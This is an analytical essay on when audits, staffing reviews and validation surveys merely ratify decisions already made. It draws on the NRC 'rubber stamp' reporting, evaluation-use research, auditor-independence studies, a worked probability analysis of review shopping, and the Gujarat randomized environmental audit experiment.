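# When audits and staffing reviews ratify decisions already made

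## What makes a review a rubber stamp

A rubber-stamp review would have approved a decision whatever the facts were. Organisations order reviews before they act, such as an audit of a programme, a study of how many staff a department needs, or a second inspection of a hospital. The commissioner, the person or body that orders the review and receives its result, usually wants to learn something. But sometimes the decision is predetermined, meaning that its maker is already committed to it in fact if not formally, and the review only makes it look respectable. Scholars of evaluation call this symbolic use. Symbolic use matters most in safety decisions, where patients, passengers or people living near a power plant rely on a review they had no part in ordering.

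*DOGE told regulator to ‘rubber stamp’ nuclear* (Camacho and Behr, 2025) describes a May 2025 meeting with the leaders of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses commercial reactors in the US. According to three unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, Adam Blake, whom the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had sent to the NRC, said that the Departments of Energy and Defense would test and approve new reactors and that the NRC would then rubber-stamp them. Neither Blake nor the White House answered the reporters. An Energy Department spokesperson pointed to the president's executive order on the subject, and the NRC said it was working quickly to carry out the president's orders.

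That September the NRC's chair, David Wright, confirmed to a Senate committee that the meeting had taken place and the phrase had been used, but he attributed it to a different speaker, the Energy Department lawyer Seth Cohen. Wright said that the NRC had replied "We don't rubber-stamp anything" and that the department's officials had accepted this (Camacho, Portuondo and Behr, 2025, *Takeaways from the big Senate NRC hearing*). Cohen may not have accepted it. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* draws on records of a meeting in Idaho that summer, at which Cohen told colleagues, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do."

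The NRC has since turned the policy into a rule, which lets applicants for a commercial licence reuse analysis and test data from Energy and Defense Department projects. Wright's successor, Ho Nieh, promised at the proposal stage that the agency would "make and own its decisions", as Nuclear News reported in *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD* (2026). The NRC wrote in the final version of October 2026 that nothing in the rule allows it to forgo an independent review, as FedScoop reported in *NRC finalizes rule*. There is good evidence that an official expected a rubber stamp and that the NRC said it would not provide one, but this doesn't settle how the NRC will act when an application arrives.

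### What each kind of review should add

An audit compares an activity with a standard, for the benefit of people who cannot easily check it themselves. *ISSAI 100*, the statement of audit principles from INTOSAI, the international body of national audit offices, lists the elements of an audit as an auditor, a party responsible for the matter, the intended users, a subject and the criteria to judge it by. Performance audits examine whether public bodies work economically, efficiently and effectively. According to the Ghana Audit Service's *Performance Audit Manual*, they seek to provide "new information, analysis or insights", which is a fair minimum for any review. An NRC employee made the same point about power plant inspections to Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency*: "We have found stuff the plants did not find."

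A staffing review assesses how many people, with which skills, a function needs to do its work. The basic calculation multiplies the number of jobs expected by the hours each one takes, then divides by the hours one qualified person can work. Suppose a licensing office expects 12 applications a year at 10,000 hours each, and a reviewer can work 1,500 hours a year. The office needs 80 reviewers. If someone assumes that new procedures will cut the work to 6,000 hours per application, the answer falls to 48, though only the assumption has changed so far. A good staffing review tests that assumption against how long the work really takes.

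Staffing reviews do not always calculate how many people the work requires. The NRC's headcount fell from 2,957 to 2,477 between July 2024 and June 2026, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, examined the effects. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion article friendly to the new regime, faults the GAO for not calculating how many applications are coming, how long each takes under the new rules and how many reviewers that requires. The GAO considered it too soon to assess whether streamlining had made up for the losses. NRC officials had told it that efficiency measures could save about 300 full-time posts, well over half of the net loss. That figure may be right, but nobody outside the agency can check it without that calculation.

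A "validation survey" can be a second inspection that checks an earlier one, or a questionnaire that asks people whether a reviewer's conclusion is true. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, accepts many hospitals on the strength of inspections by private accrediting organisations. The law requires CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, to evaluate how well each accreditor performs (CMS memorandum on the *FY 2022 Report to Congress*, 2025), so inspectors went back to a sample of hospitals. An old form for ordering such a visit, the *Request for Validation of Accreditation Survey for Hospital*, gave the state agency 60 days for a full survey and included an instruction not to warn the hospital. A questionnaire might ask a team whether it has enough people after a consultant has concluded that it does. Either kind of survey should add evidence that the first reviewer did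 not control. A questionnaire adds very little if it goes only to managers or asks staff whether they "support the new structure".

### Four histories behind one approval

Suppose a company plans to shrink a team, orders a review, and shrinks the team. An outsider who sees only that sequence cannot tell which of four things happened.

The reviewer may have been a rubber stamp who would have written the same report even if the team had been badly overworked. Or the reviewer may have looked hard, ready to object, and found the plan sound. That is honest agreement, and it can occur even when the commissioner's mind was closed from the start, since people with closed minds are sometimes right. In *MISUSE*, the evaluation scholar Michael Quinn Patton discusses "legitimative" use, in which findings support a decision that someone made before the evaluation or without regard to it. Patton counts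 this as misuse to the extent that it is deliberately manipulative, but the term describes the commissioner's conduct, and the evaluator may still have done honest work.

The commissioner may also have gone ahead despite the reviewer's objections. If the report stays private, the commissioner can still truthfully say, "we commissioned an independent review." Ignoring a review is not always wrong. Marvin Alkin, whose classification Patton sets out, thought it laudable to ignore a badly done evaluation and used harsher terms for people who deliberately ignore a good one.

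The last possibility is that the reviewer approves the decision on conditions that nobody meets. For example, the reviewer accepts a smaller team provided that the company first hires two specialists and clears a backlog, and the company then cites the approval without hiring the specialists.

The remedy depends on the case. A rubber stamp needs another reviewer, an ignored report needs to be published, and unmet conditions need a deadline and a return visit. Honest agreement needs no remedy, and an organisation that has earned it can reasonably resent being suspected.

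### Why agreement alone proves nothing

A rubber stamp differs from honest agreement in that the reviewer would have approved the decision even if the facts had weighed against it. Readers can't tell from the approval alone which of the two they are looking at.

Let *p* be the share of plans of some kind that are sound, *a* the chance that a reviewer approves a sound plan, and *b* the chance that the same reviewer approves an unsound one. After an approval, the probability that the plan is sound is

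*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose 70% of plans are sound (*p*), and a careful reviewer approves 95% of the sound ones (*a*) and 20% of the others (*b*). This reviewer's approval raises the probability that a plan is sound from 70% to about 92%. A rubber stamp approves everything, so *a* and *b* both equal 1, the formula reduces to *p*, and the probability stays at 70%. Both reviewers write "approved", so the reader needs to know *b*, which a single approval does not reveal.

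High rates of agreement between two reviewers can also mislead. In an example from the Medicare regulations, as reproduced online by CustomsMobile, state agencies re-inspect 200 facilities that one accreditor has passed or corrected, and find serious failings at 60. The accreditor had found comparable failings at only 22 of those 60. The regulation defines the "rate of disparity" as (60 − 22)/200, or 19%, which suggests that the two inspections agreed about four times in five. But the accreditor missed 38 of the 60 failing facilities, or 63%. An accreditor that passed every facility without inspecting any would have a disparity rate of 30%, and so would still agree with the second inspection 70% of the time, because most facilities were fine. A Medicare rule document in the Federal Register in June 2026 included a revision of this definition, but the arithmetic applies to any check that counts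 overall agreement.

### Seven points at which a commissioner can steer

Someone who commissions a review and wants a particular answer seldom has to ask for it. They can do much of the steering through the terms of reference, the written statement of what the reviewer is asked, may examine and must deliver. The rest happens before anyone writes the terms or after the reviewer has finished. Several examples below come from President Trump's Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The president is the commissioning party only in a loose sense, because Congress gave the NRC its licensing duty.

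1. Choice and pay of the reviewer. The commissioner can hire a friendly reviewer, dismiss an awkward one, or collect several opinions and show only the best, which is review shopping. Congress once split a single nuclear agency into a promoter and a safety regulator because it saw a conflict of interest in one body doing both, as Legal Planet's *Trump Goes Nuclear* (2025) recalls.
2. The question. Trump ordered the NRC to look "solely" at risks from new uses of a design that the Energy or Defense Department had tested, and not to revisit risks those departments had already addressed.
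3. The timing. The same order sets a limit of 18 months for a final decision on any new reactor, with a cap on the hourly fees the NRC can recover as the means of enforcement.
4. Access to evidence. In 2017, 70% of national audit offices reported full access to the information they needed; by 2023 fewer than half did, according to OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026).
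5. The standard applied. Trump told the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which treats every dose of radiation as harmful in proportion to its size, and to consider fixed limits instead.
6. Editing and publication. OECD/IDI found that 14% of national audit offices have no freedom to publish their reports.
7. Follow-up. A commissioner can accept every recommendation in public and never ask whether anyone acted on it, as with the two specialists whom the company never hired.

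Each of these has legitimate uses. Deadlines protect applicants from a regulator that stalls, and a narrow question can avoid paying twice for the same analysis. Trump's stated reason for replacing the radiation model was that it lacks a sound scientific basis. If that is true, a better standard would improve the review. Suspicion is more reasonable when several of the seven push towards the same answer.

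Audit offices drew up a similar list of the protections a reviewer needs. INTOSAI's Mexico Declaration of 2007 has eight principles of independence, including secure tenure for the head of the office, a broad mandate, unrestricted access to information, freedom over the content and timing of reports, effective follow-up and control of its own resources. None of the eight is devoted to the standard the reviewer applies. That may be a gap, since a reviewer with every other protection will still approve almost anything if the standard is low enough. Reviews can also be steered without a written rule. When OECD/IDI asked 50 audit offices what interfered with their independence, 43% of the answers concerned informal factors such as unwritten expectations and political pressure. The remark at the NRC meeting was an informal factor of this kind. Trump's order narrowed the second review, and according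 to people who described the meeting, the officials there went further and treated the review's result as settled.

### Four tests for the reader

*Did the commissioner make commitments before the reviewer reported?* Signed contracts, dismissal notices, public announcements and budgets that already book the saving can show this, and their dates are often on record even when the review is secret. Preparation alone is weak evidence, since sensible managers plan for several outcomes. It matters more how hard the preparations would have been to reverse. Courts draw a similar distinction in their own tests of predetermination. In the nuclear case, the executive order sets a goal of raising American capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050, which commits the government to a great many reactors but not to any one design. Cohen's remark in Idaho is more damaging, because it concerned what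 the regulator would do.

*Did the reviewer examine alternatives, including leaving things as they are?* A staffing review that costs only the proposed headcount cannot show that it is better than the current headcount. Patton quotes Eleanor Chelimsky, a former head of programme evaluation at the GAO, on the "single narrative", an artificially simple account that survives because someone has suppressed the evidence against it. A report with only one option is therefore worth checking more closely, though a small decision may have only one option worth the money.

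One test of whether a review is a rubber stamp is whether any finding could have changed the decision. The best time to apply it is before the review, when whoever commissions the work can still write down which result would stop the plan. Afterwards, readers have to judge from the terms of reference and from whether the reviewer had enough money and time to find anything. Under the president's order, read literally, a mistake in the Energy Department's original safety analysis would fall outside what the NRC is asked to review, so the NRC could hardly act on it. The rule is milder, because although the NRC (2026) expected in its proposal not to repeat technical reviews of the same scope, it required applicants to show how the earlier work satisfies NRC regulations, and it can still refuse them.

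The reviewer's position matters to this test as much as the wording does, because a power to refuse is worth less when its holders expect to lose their posts for using it. Trump fired commission member Christopher Hanson in June 2025. At the September hearing, another member, Matthew Marzano, told senators that the NRC would not license a reactor that failed its safety standards. He also called it a "possibility" that he would lose his job for refusing a design the administration favoured (Portuondo and Camacho, 2025, *Dem NRC members warn they could be fired over safety decisions*). Wright said he would stand by the right decision whatever the pressure.

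How often a reviewer says no is the closest an outsider can come to estimating *b*, but measuring it takes a long record. A reviewer who refuses one plan in ten will still approve ten in a row about 35% of the time, and thirty in a row about 4% of the time. A low refusal rate may also mean that weak plans never reach a verdict. In 2007 the NRC expected at least 20 applications covering 29 reactors, and most of them came to nothing, so a count of formal refusals would be a poor measure of how demanding the agency was. The count should also include withdrawals and changes that the reviewer forced. There is almost nothing to count yet for reactors that come through the Energy and Defense Departments, because the NRC's rule took effect on 25 November 2026, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis.

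## Why organisations commission reviews whose answer they know

Reviews cost money and take up staff time, so it is not obvious why anyone would commission one after making up their mind. The commissioner may want a justification, or may not have noticed how far the decision has already gone. The reviewer may move towards the client's view over the years, or may have won the job by being lenient. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same review.

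### Deciding, learning and justifying

Evaluation researchers call a use instrumental when findings feed into a decision. In an example from Patton's *Intended Uses of Findings* (2008), a school board stops funding a drug education programme because evaluators found that it did not reduce drug use. Conceptual use changes how people understand a programme without leading to any particular action. Symbolic use justifies a position already held. In Patton's second example, a police chief who wants to keep the drug programme tells the board that pupils now trust the police more, but leaves out the finding on drug use. Patton has a separate name for this, persuasive use.

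Early evaluators expected decision-makers to use their findings directly (instrumental use) and were disappointed. Carol Weiss, one of the first to study the question, concluded in 1972 that evaluations had generally had little influence on decisions about programmes. Fifteen years later, in *Evaluation for Decisions*, she told the American Evaluation Association that this influence had not noticeably increased. Knorr's *Policymakers' use of social science knowledge* (1977) asked whether policymakers used this knowledge symbolically or instrumentally. The National Research Council's *Decision Making for the Environment* (2005) cites Knorr's chapter for the instrumental role and lists justifying decisions already reached as a separate role.

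The surveys don't show that most reviews are commissioned for appearances. When Patton and a group of students followed up 20 federal health evaluations in the 1970s, 78% of the decision makers who responded said the evaluation had affected the programme, but none of the 20 had led directly to a major decision. In the most dramatic case, an administrator hoped for good news about a pilot programme, got bad news and ended it, giving the evaluation about a third of the weight in the decision. A later study of 332 Canadian evaluations found instrumental use in 55% and conceptual use in 65%. These figures rest on what participants reported about their own work, and few people would volunteer that they had commissioned a study for appearances. In a 2006 survey of evaluators with 1,014 respondents, 68% rated nonuse a great problem, while 21% said the same of intentional misuse.

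Marvin Alkin sorted cases of misuse by the client's purpose, the quality of the evaluation, the users' intentions and their technical sophistication. In this scheme, as Patton sets it out, a client who commissions an evaluation purely for publicity, to delay action or to avoid responsibility has misused it from the start, however good the work. If the client did want information, whether the evaluation was misused depends on the other three factors. Relying on a shoddy evaluation is misuse if the user is informed, but the evaluator's fault if the user is not. The scheme gives great weight to purpose, which outsiders can rarely see. Alkin also conceded that "one person's misuse is another's sensible administrative practice", and Weiss and two colleagues later saw nothing wrong with using evidence to strengthen the case for a policy that already had advocates.

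Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, divides symbolic use into two kinds, which makes purpose easier to observe. An organisation can use expertise to legitimise itself, by showing that it consults experts and deserves its budget, or to substantiate a particular position in a dispute. For example, a company might order a review of its safety team to legitimise itself, because every respectable company has one, or to substantiate a position, because it wants to win an argument with the head of that team.

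Boswell expects an organisation's motive for using research to be visible from outside. Organisations seeking legitimacy publicise their use of research widely, but their decision makers have little to do with the researchers. Officials who want to substantiate a position care about the choice of topic and about findings that help them, but not about the method, and they publicise selectively. People who want to improve their work follow the research closely and don't much care whether anyone sees them doing it. Boswell also expects officials to use research to substantiate a position only where the people in dispute accept technical evidence as a way to settle it. That may be why arguments about headcount attract reviews, since the right number of staff looks like something an expert could calculate. She illustrated the framework with the European Commission's work on immigration. She chose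 that case because conditions there favoured symbolic use, meaning use for legitimacy or to substantiate a position, so it doesn't show how common such use is elsewhere.

### Decisions that nobody remembers making

A commissioner can be committed to an answer without intending to deceive anyone. Weiss observed that many decisions "accrete" through small steps taken by people in different offices. Each step closes off some options, and people see only in retrospect that the organisation has decided something. Suppose a company freezes hiring, two people leave a team of twenty, and the finance department uses eighteen as the baseline for next year's budget. A manager then commissions a review of the team's proper size. The manager may sincerely think the question is open, but a finding that the team needs twenty-two people would now upset a budget that several departments have built on.

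Weiss also described a social motive. Officials who commission studies and cite evidence look rational to colleagues and to themselves, "because they are doing what good decision makers do". They also may not know what they need to find out. When she and others asked school staff what information would help them decide about curriculum or training, the most common answer was student test scores, whether or not the scores were relevant. Managers who request a "benchmark against similar teams" could easily be doing the same thing, naming a familiar measure whether or not it bears on their decision.

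### Procedures kept apart from the work

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the most influential account of why organisations adopt procedures that don't improve their work. The older view was that formal structures such as departments, rules and reporting lines exist to coordinate complicated tasks. Meyer and Rowan added that society has strong ideas about what a proper organisation looks like, which they call myths. These myths may be true, but organisations follow them because outsiders expect it, without checking whether they help. Organisations that conform attract money and support more easily, and those that don't can be accused of negligence.

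Following outside expectations to the letter can get in the way of the work. Organisations deal with this by decoupling, which means keeping formal procedure separate from daily work. They avoid close inspection, which might expose the gap, and proceed on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith". In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, economic modelling makes a plan respectable to investors even though nobody may read or believe the analysis, and if the plan fails, the managers can show that they acted prudently. On this account, it can be sensible to commission a review with a known answer, because the organisation mainly wants something to cite later.

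The argument should apply to some organisations more than others. Customers can inspect a car, so a car company that neglects its product for the sake of appearances will suffer. Meyer and Rowan thought that appearances mattered more to organisations such as schools and research units, whose output is hard to appraise. Safety staffing is probably a similar case, since nobody can count the accidents a good safety team prevents. Meyer and Rowan mention safety departments as units that organisations value according to outside convention, whether or not the departments make a measurable difference.

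Some of the best evidence on decoupled reviews comes from *Evaluation Use in Evaluation Systems* (Højlund, 2015), a study of the European Commission based on 58 interviews and more than a hundred Commission documents. It began with three consultants at the Danish firm COWI who evaluated European Union programmes and didn't know whether the Commission used their work. Højlund found that the Commission had set up its evaluation system mainly to show that it was accountable, and that justification was the most important use of the evaluations. Officials could usually change a programme only while designing its successor, which was also when they most needed a credible, independent evaluation to support their proposal. They did use evaluations to make changes, but these were mostly small and procedural. This supports Meyer and Rowan's account of why organisations adopt formal procedures, but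 suggests that the procedure and the real work were less separate than their account implies.

It also matters who demanded the review. Funders and boards often order reviews because they can't see what managers are doing, which is a good reason. *Understanding evaluation use from an organisational perspective* (Kupiec, Celińska-Janowicz and Pattyn, 2023) describes Robert Picciotto's work on how the choice of commissioner and evaluator affects what organisations gain from an evaluation. When decision makers hire an independent evaluator themselves, Picciotto expects them to learn little. When they evaluate themselves, he expects them to use the findings. He expects both learning and accountability only when commissioner, evaluator and decision maker are at arm's length from one another. If he is right, readers learn little from the label "independent" when the person who made the decision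 also hired the consultant.

### Auditing the paperwork

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, made a related argument in *The Audit Society* (1997), which is mainly about the spread of auditing in Britain. A large organisation does too much for auditors to inspect directly, so they examine its own system of controls. They check whether a procedure exists, whether the right person signed and whether the records are complete. Power calls this the control of control. Managers respond by producing more records to make their organisations easier to audit. The audit may then become a ritual that does not affect the main work, as Meyer and Rowan would expect, or it may "colonise" the work, so that staff focus on whatever the auditors can check.

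Suppose an auditor visits a company whose safety team is a third too small. The company has a staffing policy and an annual capacity assessment, both signed by an executive, so the auditor truthfully reports that staffing controls are in place. This can happen without the auditor being biased or anyone steering the result. A reader who takes the report as evidence that the team is large enough is assuming something the auditor never checked.

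Checking controls is still often the right method, because a good control system catches errors every day, while an auditor who looked only at a sample of the work might miss most of them. Power's criticism applies when nobody tests whether the controls work, for instance by comparing the capacity assessment with the hours people actually put in. He offered his criticism as an interpretation of a broad trend and did not measure how often audits fail in this way.

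### How an honest reviewer can drift

Managers hire, pay and can replace the auditors who check their company's accounts, though investors rely on the result. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that this dependence biases auditors without their noticing, a process they call moral seduction. In their example, an auditor first approves an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. The next year the client goes slightly over the edge, and the auditor overlooks it because an objection would cast doubt on the earlier approval. In the third year the auditor endorses a clear breach, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year they are covering up the breaches together. The same could happen in staffing reviews, because a reviewer who accepted eighteen people last year would have to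 explain why sixteen is too few this year.

Moore and colleagues draw on psychological research showing that people with a stake in a conclusion, including professionals, look for evidence that supports it and examine the rest more harshly. People are also more willing to go along with someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. This is a problem for auditing, where the client prepares the figures and the auditor only has to accept or reject them. A staffing reviewer who worked out the number of staff needed before seeing the manager's proposal might be better able to resist it. Auditors also have a reason to accept the client's figures because refusing loses them income and goodwill now, while exposure is uncertain and may be years away.

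Making reviewers justify their judgments doesn't necessarily help. According to Moore and colleagues, people who must explain a judgment to an audience whose views they know tend to shift towards those views, and an auditor usually knows what the client wants. Reviewers are more likely to think self-critically when they respect the audience but can't guess its opinion. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, had an internal group to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled that group's recommendations on Enron.

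If the bias is unconscious, a search for incriminating memos will usually fail. When the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, held hearings in 2000, its commissioners looked for an email or memo proving deliberate corruption, and the accounting industry replied that consulting work had not tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues answer that there may be no corrupt intent to record. That is a fair reply, but the lack of memos isn't evidence of unconscious bias, since honest auditors would leave none either. Experiments come closer to testing the theory. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that participants' private judgments matched their biased public ones, so they seem to have believed what they said.

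The evidence from real audits was less settled in 2006. Moore and colleagues call the evidence on hiring and firing indirect, and cite studies on both sides of whether large consulting fees bias auditors. Audit firms also have to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* reports that the profession's institute recognises the pressures but contends that auditors can be independent enough for users to rely on them. Nelson, a critic, argued for trusting the profession and gathering more data before any reform. *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (Bazerman, Moore and colleagues, 2006) replied that doing nothing was the greater risk. Much of that disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof while the data are poor.

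### How competition favours agreeable reviewers

Competition for clients can produce lenient approvals even if no reviewer's judgment changes. Suppose, for illustration, that half the reviewers in a market are strict and refuse 50% of the plans they see, while the other half are lenient and refuse 10%. All of them are honest. Each client stays with its reviewer after an approval and picks a new one at random after a refusal. Strict reviewers then lose clients at five times the rate lenient ones do, so lenient reviewers eventually have five of every six clients. This happens even if clients don't know which reviewers are lenient. Clients who do know can go to a lenient reviewer from the start.

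Some evidence supports the assumption about switching. Moore and colleagues cite studies in which companies were more likely to change auditors after a critical report. They also describe "low-balling", in which an audit firm offers a cheap first audit in the hope of profitable work later. Some evidence suggests that this makes auditors more willing to give in to clients. By 1999, services other than auditing brought in 70% of the major accounting firms' profits. Other researchers have argued that big firms should resist pressure better because they can afford to lose any one client, but studies of firm size have been inconclusive. The partner in charge of an account may depend heavily on it even if the firm does not.

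The same paper quotes a figure about stock analysts, whose employers wanted business from the companies the analysts rated. In 2000, while the Nasdaq index fell by about 40%, 99% of brokerage analysts' recommendations were "strong buy", "buy" or "hold", so an investor could have learned very little from another "buy".

### What an approval is worth after shopping

When a commissioner goes review shopping, the effect on the reader is easy to calculate. The following figures are again invented.

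Suppose 1,000 companies each have a safety team, and half the teams are adequately staffed. An honest reviewer approves adequate staffing 90% of the time and inadequate staffing 20% of the time. If each company commissions one review, 450 of the adequately staffed teams are approved, and so are 100 of the others. Of the 550 approved teams, 450 are adequately staffed, so an approval raises the chance that staffing is adequate from 50% to about 82%.

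Suppose each company now secretly commissions three independent reviews and publishes the best one. An adequately staffed company gets no approval only if all three reviewers refuse, which has a probability of 0.1³, or one in a thousand, so practically all 500 can publish an approval. For an inadequately staffed company, the probability of three refusals is 0.8³, or 51.2%, so 244 of those 500 can also publish one. An approval now raises the probability that a company is adequately staffed to only 500/744, or about 67%, even though every reviewer is honest and as careful as before.

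A rubber stamp would approve all 1,000 companies, so the chance that an approved company has an adequately staffed team would stay at 50%. Shopping for an approval also brings that chance closer to 50% as the number of reviews grows. If *a* and *b* are again the chances that one reviewer approves a sound case and an unsound one, the chance of at least one approval from *k* independent reviews is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*k* for an adequately staffed team and 1 − (1 − *b*)^*k* for an inadequately staffed one. With the figures above, the chance that an approved team is adequately staffed falls to about 60% with five reviews and 53% with ten.

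The harm comes from secrecy, because three reviews are more informative than one if the reader sees them all. Three approvals would put the chance of adequate staffing at about 99%, and one approval with two refusals would put it below 7%. In the second case, a reader who sees only the approval and doesn't know about the shopping will put the chance at 82%. A reader who suspects shopping everywhere will put it at 67% after any approval, even if the company commissioned a single review and would have published any result. Honest commissioners therefore have a reason to register a review publicly before it starts.

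The calculation assumes that the reviewers err independently. If all three use the same data from the commissioner, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and extra reviews will give a shopper few new chances of approval and an honest reader little new information. A gradual drift in one reviewer's standards can do as much harm as shopping. If that reviewer comes to approve 44% of inadequately staffed teams instead of 20%, a team they approve also has only about a 67% chance of being adequately staffed, and nobody reading the approval could tell whether the reviewer had drifted or the commissioner had shopped around.

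### The case for reviewing a decision already made

A review can still be useful even if it can't reverse a decision. A reviewer who can't stop a company from shrinking its safety team may still persuade it to keep the two people who know how the alarms work. The report is also a dated record of what managers knew, which investigators can use later. If it lists the risks, it can embarrass a manager who ignored them, although Meyer and Rowan saw such records chiefly as protection for managers.

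Commissioners who expect confirmation sometimes learn something new. An official with 29 years in the federal government told Patton's team that one evaluation had supported facts he already knew, but had also startled him by showing that perceptions of the organisation were worse than he expected. His office later changed how it chose what to work on. Others said an evaluation had sped up a change they already favoured. Weiss thought the largest effects came more slowly, as findings spread among officials, journalists and interest groups and altered what people took for granted. A report that changed nothing in its own programme might still influence the next programme.

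Reviews may also deter managers from proposing changes that a reviewer would oppose. Suppose a manager wants to cut a team from twenty people to eight, but expects a reviewer to object and so proposes fourteen. The reviewer approves. Nobody else sees the plan for eight, and only the approval is recorded, although the review may have saved six jobs that mattered. This effect would not appear even in a count that included withdrawn proposals and forced changes.

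These are good arguments for late reviews but weaker ones for rubber stamps. Once managers learn that a reviewer would also have approved eight, the review no longer deters them. Conditions achieve little if no one checks that they are met, and a record is only useful if it includes the bad news. The defence therefore depends on the reviewer being free to write an unwelcome report, even if the commissioner can ignore it.

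Reviews ordered to justify a decision can also make staff distrust evaluation. Patton relays a story from two writers on government performance, who heard it from a friend at a popular public programme. Officials who wanted to end the programme's funding ordered a more extensive set of evaluations to prove that it didn't work. The programme kept its funding, but its staff concluded that evaluation was a weapon for people with a bias. This is a single second-hand story, but such staff would plausibly be less candid with the next evaluator.

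### Predictions that could fail

Nearly any approval can be made to fit one of these explanations afterwards, so an explanation is useful only if it rules something out. Kupiec and colleagues found that organisational theories of how evaluations are used sometimes gave conflicting predictions and didn't always match what researchers observed. The simplified predictions below could be checked against records or experiments.

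| Explanation | What it leads one to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic use to support a position (Boswell) | Commissioners publish helpful findings and shelve unhelpful ones | They publish at the same rate whatever the finding |
| Decoupling (Meyer and Rowan) | Organisations order reviews under outside pressure, and the work stays the same | Staffing regularly changes in line with the reviews, even where output is hard to measure |
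| Control of control (Power) | Audit ratings follow the quality of the paperwork more closely than the quality of the work | Ratings predict overload or accidents well |
| Unintended drift (Moore and colleagues) | Reviewers privately believe their lenient findings, and leniency grows with the length of the relationship | Private opinions are much harsher than signed ones, or long relationships make no difference |
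| Competition for clients | Strict reviewers lose business, and approvals fall when a third party assigns the reviewer | Clients stay after a refusal as often as after an approval |
| Value of late reviews | Managers propose safer plans when they expect a review, and they meet its conditions | Plans and results are the same with or without a review |

Drift and competition are the hardest pair to separate in ordinary records, because both produce many lenient approvals. One way is to follow the same reviewers over time. If each becomes more lenient the longer a client stays, that points to drift, while stable differences between reviewers, with clients moving towards the lenient ones, point to competition. Another way is to assign reviewers at random instead of letting clients choose, which removes the effect of competition but leaves any bias that comes from working for one side.

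## Experiments on who chooses and pays the reviewer

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment by economists and a pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They tested random assignment on working auditors, changing who chose and paid the auditors of several hundred factories.

### Gujarat before the experiment

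In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year, because it thought ordinary inspections had failed. Each factory hired and paid a certified audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

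Neither the regulator nor the factory owners thought the system worked. The regulator considered the audits too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave them only a cursory look. Factory owners went to court to abolish the requirement, arguing that the regulator never followed up. Many auditors can't have been taking all the required samples, because factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees.

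### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, a factory had to accept an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges also did back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings to test whether the auditors had reported truthfully. The staff arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.

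In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To measure misreporting under the old rules, the researchers sent the same colleges to a sample of the other factories near the end of the second year. The auditors there had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay.

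The pattern is clearest in the readings for airborne dust. Auditors working under the old rules reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, and 73% as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. If the auditors' readings had clustered there because factories saved money by cleaning up only as far as the law required, or because the regulator had set the limit to suit them, the back-check readings would have clustered there too. The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the back-checks found. A lenient auditor has no reason to hide a good result, so some auditors were probably inventing numbers to save the cost of measuring.

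The table gives the share of readings within the legal limit for all pollutants together, worked out from the researchers' estimates.

| | Factory chooses and pays the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. These figures also give a rough value for *b*, the chance that a reviewer approves something unsound. If the back-checks were right, auditors chosen by the factories passed at least 65% of the readings that were over the limit. Under the new rules, that minimum fell to about 14%. A reader who saw a pass under the old rules could be at most 66% confident that it was correct, little better than the 56% they could have assumed without any audit. Under the new rules, that maximum rose to about 92%.

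In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both the old rules and the new ones, which changed who chose and paid the auditor. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, reports under the new rules were still 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit. The result therefore can't be explained by better auditors volunteering for the new scheme.

### Whether the factories polluted less

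About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, a modest drop relative to the usual spread of readings. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the effect. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

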